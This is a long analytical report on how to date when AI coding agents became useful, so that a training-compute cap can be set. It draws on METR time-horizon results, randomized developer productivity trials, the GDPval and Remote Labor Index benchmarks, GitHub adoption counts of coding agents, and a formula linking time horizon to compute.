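METR measures a task's length by how long it takes contractors who know the field but are new to the project. To test how much familiarity with a project matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some faults to fix in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

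If "one hour" meant an hour for somebody who already knows the code, a system would need a METR horizon of 5 to 18 hours to reach it. The first system to reach the one-hour milestone would then be Opus 4.5 at the earliest, and possibly a model after Opus 4.6, instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No other choice examined so far moves an early milestone as much, but this result depends on a small set of faults in one organisation's software.

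The same difference may explain much of the apparent contradiction between METR's results and those from real workplaces. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the October rates, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

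Naam is right that the chart doesn't show how long a job people can safely hand over at work. But OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so if the hours in OpenAI's data are theirs, METR's 12 hours should be divided by 5 to 18 for a fair comparison. That gives a range of 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes, which includes OpenAI's result. Some of the gap probably remains, since OpenAI's agents in October should have been better than a model from February.

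The rest may come from how tidy METR's tasks are. They come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer, while real work often involves other people, changing circumstances and no agreed test of success. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but were improving at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR's later work, including its study of code maintainers, found that performance drops substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole result.

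#### Differences between fields

Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed most of the office jobs in OSWorld 2.0, even among those under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon on such work was probably well below 45 minutes. Opus 4.7's predecessor had a horizon of around 12 hours on METR's software tasks, at least 16 times as long.

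Even within AI research, whether a system can finish a task depends as much on the kind of task as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can use these checks to train models by reinforcement learning, so the gap between fields may persist.

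METR accepts most of these limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because the figure describes newcomers' work, mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR does claim that how long these tasks take people predicts fairly well which ones a model can do, and that the horizon has grown exponentially by any reasonable analysis.

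### Which length to choose

Kwa and colleagues give a reason for choosing one hour. Their tasks of about ten minutes include the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project, such as setting up a common package. The shortest tasks that could be worth paying for as separate projects take about an hour, and the eight-hour tasks are valuable pieces of software. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour therefore has about an even chance of finishing something a customer might have bought from a freelancer.

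The measurement is also strongest at one hour. That length is above the range in which Fithian found that length hardly affects difficulty, and well below the lengths at which METR has too few tasks and most of the task times are estimates. By the one-hour milestone, the first usefully agentic system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet or, on a stricter reading, o3. By the 50% milestone on SWE-bench Verified, it was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few months earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tests reward repairing and writing code that a program can check.

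The choice between a one-hour and a one-day horizon depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. An agent that completes well-described, hour-long coding tasks half the time still needs someone to choose its tasks and check the results, so a person worried only about AI replacing human workers could reasonably wait for a one-day horizon. That choice would rest on Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon has a lower bound of 5.3 hours and whose training compute is even harder to estimate than that of the 2025 models. A person who wants the cap to stop short of autonomous AI research has a better reason to choose one hour, because a scaffold can assign hour-long coding tasks one after another.

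## Milestones set by time saved and paid work done

A system can pass a test and still waste its user's time, because scores on SWE-bench and OSWorld don't account for the work of describing the task, waiting for the result, reading it and fixing it. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, which suggests that the fixes can be substantial. To find out whether agents are useful, researchers have to time people working with and without them, count what people finish, or submit the AI's work to someone who would otherwise pay a person to do it.

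### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR ran the most careful timing study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that job. The programmers completed 246 jobs averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI not allowed.

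When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit files and run commands. In 44 recorded jobs that METR examined, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, its "thinking" mode in 25%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23% and GPT-4o in 11%. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time |
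|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief after the work | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. Simply dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, but the coin had assigned slightly longer jobs to AI. By the programmers' own forecasts, those jobs would have taken 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. METR corrected for this by fitting

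log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise. The slowdown is e^b − 1, or 19%.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking lines of code had to stay so that old data would still load. AI slowed them most on the kinds of work they knew best. It didn't slow them down at all on tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings.

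METR's time horizons make the slowdown less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour is based on how long tasks take newcomers to the code, and the people who maintained METR's own code worked 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. By that conversion, the horizon would be only 3 to 12 minutes for the programmers who were slowed down, whose tasks averaged two hours.

The trial is good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used with the tools of the time, did not save experts time on their own code. But Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from 16 experts in mature projects, and say their results are consistent with large savings in new projects or unfamiliar code. Most of the programmers also kept using Cursor after the study, perhaps because it made the work easier even when it slowed them down.

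### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that with AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

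METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the programmers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

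*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate what the missing tasks and people would have added. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions deliberately favourable to AI.

A refusal to work without AI is only weak evidence that AI saves time. The programmers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. Surveys have the same weakness. In a survey that METR published in May 2026 (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. Respondents thought that AI had already multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people,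 and value isn't the same as speed, but METR itself suspects that the survey answers are too high. Its staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The second trial's results would be hard to attribute to a particular model even if they were reliable. METR mentions the coding agents Claude Code and Codex but not the models they used, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out between August and November 2025.

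### More code, but fewer extra products

AI was already helping programmers before it could act as an agent. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Copilot then ran on Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model (not the later agent of the same name), and only suggested the next lines of code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues (2026) combined three company experiments with 4,867 programmers and found that a similar tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points. The milestone therefore has to be the first measured benefit from agents, because the first measured benefit from any AI would point to a model older than GPT-4 that could not act for itself.

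*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) separates the two by following more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. It compares each adopter with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, because many programmers in the same year might have been using AI privately. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40%. Agents that work under the programmer's supervision brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool at each stage of making software.

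| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next. At zero, extra code would be no use without extra human effort, and above one it could largely make up for the lack of it. Their model sets a ceiling on what one stage can gain from unlimited input if its human effort stays fixed:

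ceiling = (1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%. With σ = 0.25, the exponent is −1/3. If θ were 0.5, an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

Even the 30% increase in releases may overstate the benefit to users. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen in most app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The study's data on individual programmers also covers only public projects, so it excludes most software that companies write for themselves.

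#### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses private records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The data covers 802 programmers, 564 of whom were active in at least three months. Among those 564, programmers active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

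Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared changes in each programmer's output with changes in coworkers' output over the same months. By this measure, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose about 12% when a programmer started using AI, then kept growing with use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

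The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise. The extra work fell on reviewers, whose load doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Some of the gain therefore came from checking less by hand, and the company may not yet have seen all the problems this causes.

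The gain was 44% in projects created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's usefulness depends on the code as well as the model. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI didn't help experts working on old, large projects.

The study cannshow which model made the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during the period, but the company's records don't show who used which. The researchers tried to estimate the effect of each release, but an invented release in August 2025, tested the same way, had as large an apparent effect as the real ones.

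### Near-parity and near-failure in the same month

Two tests published in October 2025 measured whether AI could do work that people are paid for. OpenAI's GDPval suggested that the best model was almost as good as experienced professionals, but the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, suggested that AI could do almost none of the work it was given. Both tests included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

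*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and typically produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI's work with a person's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, did best of the AI models. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the person's in 47.6% of comparisons.

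*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 complete projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Freelancers had already done most of them for pay. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and cost a median of $200. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

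| System | Projects done to standard | What people had charged for those projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Manus is a commercial agent product rather than a model, so its score can't be tied to a particular training run. Its rank also means little, because Manus completed only six projects and GPT-5 four. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or a house that looked different from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

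Longer projects explain only a small part of the gap. The best system on GDPval had odds of success of about 0.91 to 1, roughly 35 times the odds of 0.026 to 1 for the best system on the Remote Labor Index. The freelance projects were about four times as long on average. If odds fell in proportion to length, as they did for the invented agent in the explanation of METR's curve, length would account for a factor of four and leave a factor of almost nine unexplained.

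Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the rest. GDPval consists largely of office documents, which models handle well. Many of the freelance projects require the worker to check the result by watching a video, walking through a 3D model or playing a game, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the agents were bad at this. The agents' few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data displays. GDPval also gives the model everything it needs in one request and leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request contained less context.

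Grading differed too. GDPval's experts ranked unlabelled work, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The freelance evaluators knew which submission came from AI and used the freelancer's version as the standard, which may have made them stricter.

GDPval is closer to a test of AI as a tool, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of AI as a replacement worker. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that experts could save time and money on GDPval's tasks by trying OpenAI's models first, checking the result and doing the job by hand if necessary. Someone who wants to keep tools but forbid replacements might therefore accept near-parity on GDPval and object to a high score on the Remote Labor Index. The launch scores don't show when that objection would begin to apply, because they cover models from mid-2025, and agents' scores on computer-use tests have risen a great deal since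 then.

### When did agents first clearly help?

Programmers in general first clearly benefited from agents sometime between early 2025 and April 2026. An earlier date is very unlikely, because widely used coding agents appeared only at the start of 2025. By April 2026, He and colleagues had measured a large gain at one company, and Demirer and colleagues had found more releases among people who adopted agents during 2025. Neither study assigned AI at random, but they used different data and found effects in the same direction. The second half of 2025 is a reasonable guess, though no study isolates that period.

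For experts working on mature code, only the early bound is firm. METR's first trial found a slowdown in early 2025, its second was inconclusive, and the gain in the older projects that He and colleagues studied was too small to be sure of. Outside software, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to parity with human professionals on GDPval, but GDPval measured the quality of the work and only calculated the time saved. The Remote Labor Index shows that none of the systems tested by October 2025 could do most freelance projects unaided.

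A window of more than a year is too wide to pick out one model. It runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 and includes Claude Opus 4, whose estimated training compute is more than four times that of 3.7 Sonnet. The late end of the window also depends on programmers' experience, since their gains kept growing as they used the tools more. A regulator who waited for proof of usefulness would attribute some of the gains from experience to the newest model and could set the compute cap too high.

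Agents passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024 and reached a one-hour time horizon in early 2025, before anyone had measured a clear benefit from them at work. The usefulness studies are therefore more useful for checking those milestones than for choosing a FLOP figure. They suggest that a cap based on either milestone would be somewhat below the compute of the first agents that clearly saved people time.

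## Milestones set by the adoption of coding agents

Studies of time saved leave more than a year of uncertainty about when coding agents began to help. Adoption is another way to estimate that date. Programmers can always go back to writing code by hand, so widespread use over many months is some evidence that agents are worth using. Adoption is also well recorded, because programmers develop a great deal of software in public on GitHub, where every change has a date.

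### Completion, chat and agents

Code completion suggests the next line or block as the programmer types, and GitHub Copilot has offered it since June 2021. A chat assistant writes a function or a test on request, and the programmer decides what to do with it. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a reported fault, and may submit the result as a pull request. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, in pursuit of a goal.

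Only agents count towards this milestone, because with completion and chat the programmer still chooses every step. Counting all AI tools would put the date much too early. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) found that 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, but only 14% of respondents used agents daily at work, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Using Copilot or Cursor doesn't necessarily mean using agents either, since both offered completion and chat before they added agents.

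### How researchers find an agent's work

Completion leaves no mark in the finished code, but agents often do. Researchers look for three kinds of trace:

- Signatures in commits. Claude Code names Claude as a co-author of its commits unless the user turns this off.
- The author or branch of a pull request. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, submits work from its own account, and pull requests from OpenAI's Codex come from branches whose names start with "codex/".
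- Configuration files. Programmers write instructions for an agent in files such as CLAUDE.md and usually store them with the code.

Any one of these traces gives a misleading count. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 Claude Code commits by autumn 2025. A search for commits from the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Even which agent appears to lead the market depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted. Codex wrote more pull requests than any other agent, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. A census based on pull requests missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters they had found through commits.

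Researchers can't identify the missing agent work by its style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the signatures from millions of commits and trained programs to tell which ones agents had written. Only a third of the commits that the best program flagged had originally carried an agent's signature. People also have trouble recognizing agents' work. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected an 8,770-line contribution as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits shows who was right.

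Counts of agent use on GitHub are therefore minimums. False matches are a much smaller problem; Robbes and colleagues found a rate of 0.5 to 1% in a manual check.

### How far agents had spread

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its first version ran to 22 June 2025 and had 456,535 pull requests. Codex had written 90% of them, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks earlier. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version, which runs to 1 August 2025 and has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

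These totals show that many people tried agents in mid-2025, but not that established projects relied on them. Only 7,122 of the pull requests in AIDev's first version, or 1.6%, were in repositories with more than 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. AIDev also doesn't show what share of all projects used agents.

Robbes and colleagues did measure that share. They selected 128,018 recently active projects with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and searched them for traces of more than 50 agents. On 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or instructions for GitHub to ignore such files. Another 12,951 had commits by agents but no agent files. Together, the two groups made up 22.2% of the sample.

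Robbes and colleagues also made a higher estimate to allow for hidden use. Among the projects with agent files, only 61% had visible agent commits. If agents' commits are equally hard to see in the other projects, the 12,951 found through visible commits are 61% of a total of about 21,200. Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives 28.7% of the sample, though they call this a very rough approximation.

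The same team gave an earlier estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) and a later one in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

| Date of count | Older projects | Projects created after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 to 19% | Not measured |
| 21 February 2026 | 22 to 29% | Not measured |
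| April 2026 | 26 to 33% | 72 to 76% |

A project counts as an adopter after a single agent commit, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work agents did. In February 2026, agents helped write about 7% of commits in the median older project with visible agent commits. The median was close to 30% for the newer projects, but many of those are tools for AI agents, and their makers are unusually keen to use agents.

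Agents' visible share of commits stayed small in old and popular projects. Horikawa and colleagues examined 1,226 repositories that were created before April 2020 and had received at least one pull request from an agent. Agents signed about 6% of the commits made between June 2025 and August 2026, not counting Codex, which the method can't detect. This fits the finding that AI raised output less in older projects than in new ones.

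### Which pull requests people merged

A merged pull request is a better sign of usefulness than one that was only submitted, because somebody had to decide that the change belonged in the project. The table gives merge rates for popular repositories in Li and colleagues' first dataset. The last column leaves out pull requests that had been neither merged nor rejected.

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Merged, as a share of decided |
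|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

People merged agents' pull requests less often than those written by humans, but part of the gap comes from pull requests that had not yet been accepted or rejected. These lower Copilot's merge rate the most because it opens a pull request before doing the work, so its unfinished attempts count as unmerged.

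The rates also depend heavily on which pull requests researchers include. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a filtered part of AIDev and found rates of 68% for Copilot and 78% for Codex. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives 45% and 83% for the same two agents. Not all the rates improved over time. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude, Copilot and Devin had higher merge rates in the fourth quarter than in the first, while Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the fourth.

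A merge doesn't prove that anyone examined the code. In Li and colleagues' data, 58% of agents' pull requests and 75% of people's had no recorded review. "Half of pull requests merged" would therefore be a poor milestone. Several agents had already passed it by June 2025, and whether Copilot had depends on how one counts.

### What developers and firms reported

Surveys can reach people whose code is private. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about 31% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used agents at least once a month. According to Stack Overflow, the share of respondents who used agents daily at work had risen from 14% to 37% by April 2026, and was 40% among developers alone.

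JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) has much higher figures. In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Daily use probably didn't grow from 40% to 68% that quickly. JetBrains adjusted its sample to resemble the world's developers, while Stack Overflow asked a wider range of people about agents in any kind of work. JetBrains also sells coding agents, so its figures call for some caution. Stack Overflow's later annual survey can't resolve the difference, because it combined AI tools and agents in one question, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* explains.

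Companies report slower progress. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures cover agents for any purpose. Only 10% of all respondents reported scaling agents in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. That is compatible with the developer surveys, since many of the organisations employ few programmers, and programmers can use an agent daily without a company-wide programme.

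### How much code is AI-written

The most striking figures come from AI developers reporting on themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is good evidence that agents became central to work at Anthropic, but weak evidence about the wider economy. Anthropic's engineers know the models exceptionally well, can use them before release and don't pay the retail price. The company also has a commercial interest in the figure, which outsiders can't check.

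Web developers reported a similar but smaller rise. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that 7,258 survey respondents put the AI-generated share of their code at 56% on average, up from 28% the year before. But anyone could take the survey, and people who already use AI are more likely to answer questions about it, as beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* points out. The question also covers code completion and chat, so the answers can't show when agents arrived.

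Even an accurate measure of the share of code written by agents would overstate their contribution. Agents write long changes, and Demirer and colleagues found that software releases grew far less than lines of code did.

### The products and their users

The release dates below come mainly from Li and colleagues, and the models from the developers' own announcements.

| Product | Public release | Model at release |
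|---|---|---|
| Devin | December 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Cursor's agent mode | Around the turn of 2025 | Chosen by the user |
| Claude Code | Preview in February 2025, general release in May | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Claude 4 |
| Codex | May 2025 | A version of o3 |

Claude Code has the clearest record of adoption. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts 7.8 million commits with Claude Code's signature, by 185,517 authors, in the product's first 13 months. Anthropic has said that its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) from Claude Code reached $1 billion in November 2025 and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. By then, people and companies were clearly paying for an agent, whether or not it made them faster.

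Its signature can also include a label naming the model, such as Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers could use this label to count each model's users, which would remove one of the main objections to basing a compute cap on adoption. However, *Agentic Delegation* uses the label only for description, and most other agents don't leave a comparable one.

Some programmers have described a sudden change at the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents did not yet work well enough to employ like an intern. In January 2026 he wrote that the share of his coding done with agents had risen from about 20% to 80% between November and December. His recent scepticism makes his account somewhat more credible. It also matches the GitHub data, in which adoption sped up at the start of 2026, a change that Robbes and colleagues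 connect with the release of better models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

Still, this is one expert's impression of his own work, and the programmers in METR's first trial wrongly believed AI had made them faster. Forecasts from people who make the products deserve even less weight. Boris Cherny, the lead engineer on Claude Code, said in 2025 that there was a good chance people would stop using traditional code editors by the end of the year. In mid-2026, 39% of Copilot's users still used it in JetBrains' editors.

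### Why adoption lags behind ability

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet could fix about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in October 2024, but Robbes and colleagues found very little use of agents that year. Adoption lagged partly because programmers needed an interface that let the model work in their own files, ask permission and show its changes, and Anthropic didn't make Claude Code generally available until May 2025.

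Adoption also depends on whether people have heard of a product. In January 2026, eight months after Codex came out, only 27% of developers knew of it and 3% used it at work, according to JetBrains. By the middle of the year, 65% knew of it and 16% used it. Better models probably contributed to this growth, as did publicity.

Developers have also been slow to trust AI. The share who distrusted its accuracy rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, according to Tech Brew, even as the models improved. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust was the main barrier to learning with AI, and weekly users mentioned it more often than daily users. Operating costs were also limiting AI use at several of the firms McKinsey surveyed, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*.

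For all these reasons, dating usefulness by adoption tends to give too late a date. A high adoption threshold, like waiting for proof of time saved, could lead to choosing a newer model than necessary and setting the cap too loose.

Adoption can also come before agents are useful. Managers may require it, as at the company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 50% of senior executives used agents daily, and Stack Overflow thinks executive support is shaping what companies buy. Most programmers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

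#### The case for adoption

The best argument for an adoption milestone is that usefulness depends on what people want. They may value an agent because it saves effort, lets them do something else while it works, or makes an unfamiliar job possible. Measurements of how long tasks take don't reflect any of these benefits. Test scores reflect even less, because the person who writes the test decides which tasks matter. People who pay for an agent month after month have weighed its errors against its benefits in their own work.

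Developers also seem to choose AI coding tools more for quality than fashion. JetBrains found that between January and mid-2026, the share of professional developers using Claude Code rose from 18% to 39%, while Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12%. Four-fifths of Claude Code's users called it their main AI coding tool. However, fashion could produce the same numbers.

This argument justifies using adoption to confirm that agents had become useful, but not to find when they first became useful, because people can't adopt a system until someone turns it into a product and they hear about it.

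### Three adoption thresholds

The data supports three thresholds with reasonably clear dates.

| Threshold | Date | Leading models then in use |
|---|---|---|
| Projects begin to adopt agents at a faster rate | End of February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| One in five established GitHub projects has traces of agents | Late October 2025 to mid-January 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
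| Half of professional developers use agents daily | April to July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and later models |

Robbes and colleagues found the first rise in the rate of adoption at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code. Using this rise as the threshold would identify a single model, but part of the rise may come from how they detected agents. Claude Code signs its commits by default, while Cursor's agent left almost no trace in them, so a switch from Cursor to Claude Code would look like new adoption.

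The one-in-five date comes from assuming steady growth between the October and February counts. The crossing falls in late October using the high estimates (19% and 28.7%) and in mid-January using the low ones (15% and 22.2%). The date for daily use is less certain because it relies on two different kinds of survey, Stack Overflow's (40%) and JetBrains' (68%).

Of the three milestones, adoption by one in five projects is the best for checking a cap on training compute. That share is too high to reflect only a small group of enthusiasts, and it comes from inspecting projects instead of asking people. It can't identify which model made coding agents useful, but it sets a latest plausible date. About a fifth of established projects had already adopted coding agents by January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they became useful only with the models of mid-2026.

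## How much extra compute a harder milestone implies

Someone who finds the early milestones too easy can choose a harder one, such as a time horizon of a working day instead of an hour. A harder milestone should take more training compute and so support a higher cap. Comparing the models that reached each milestone doesn't show how much more, because developers changed their methods between models and outsiders know the compute only roughly. Researchers have instead estimated the effect of adding compute while training methods stay the same. By their estimates the effect is small, and even a modest increase in difficulty takes tens or hundreds of times the compute. In practice, developers achieved such increases with hardly any more compute, so the estimates should be used with caution.

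### A formula linking horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's 50% time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, and so did the compute that AI developers spent on research and training. The model assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods. It also assumes that methods improve at a rate set by the compute spent on experiments. Under these assumptions, both trends can be steady only if a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. As an equation:

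log Y = a + g(log A + log C)

- Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes.
- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- A is the efficiency of the training methods. If A doubles, each FLOP achieves as much as two did before.
- g is the elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%.
- a is a constant that sets the starting level.

If the methods stay the same, A is fixed, and a plot of log Y against log C should be a straight line with slope g. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in size but hardly in method. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other tests.

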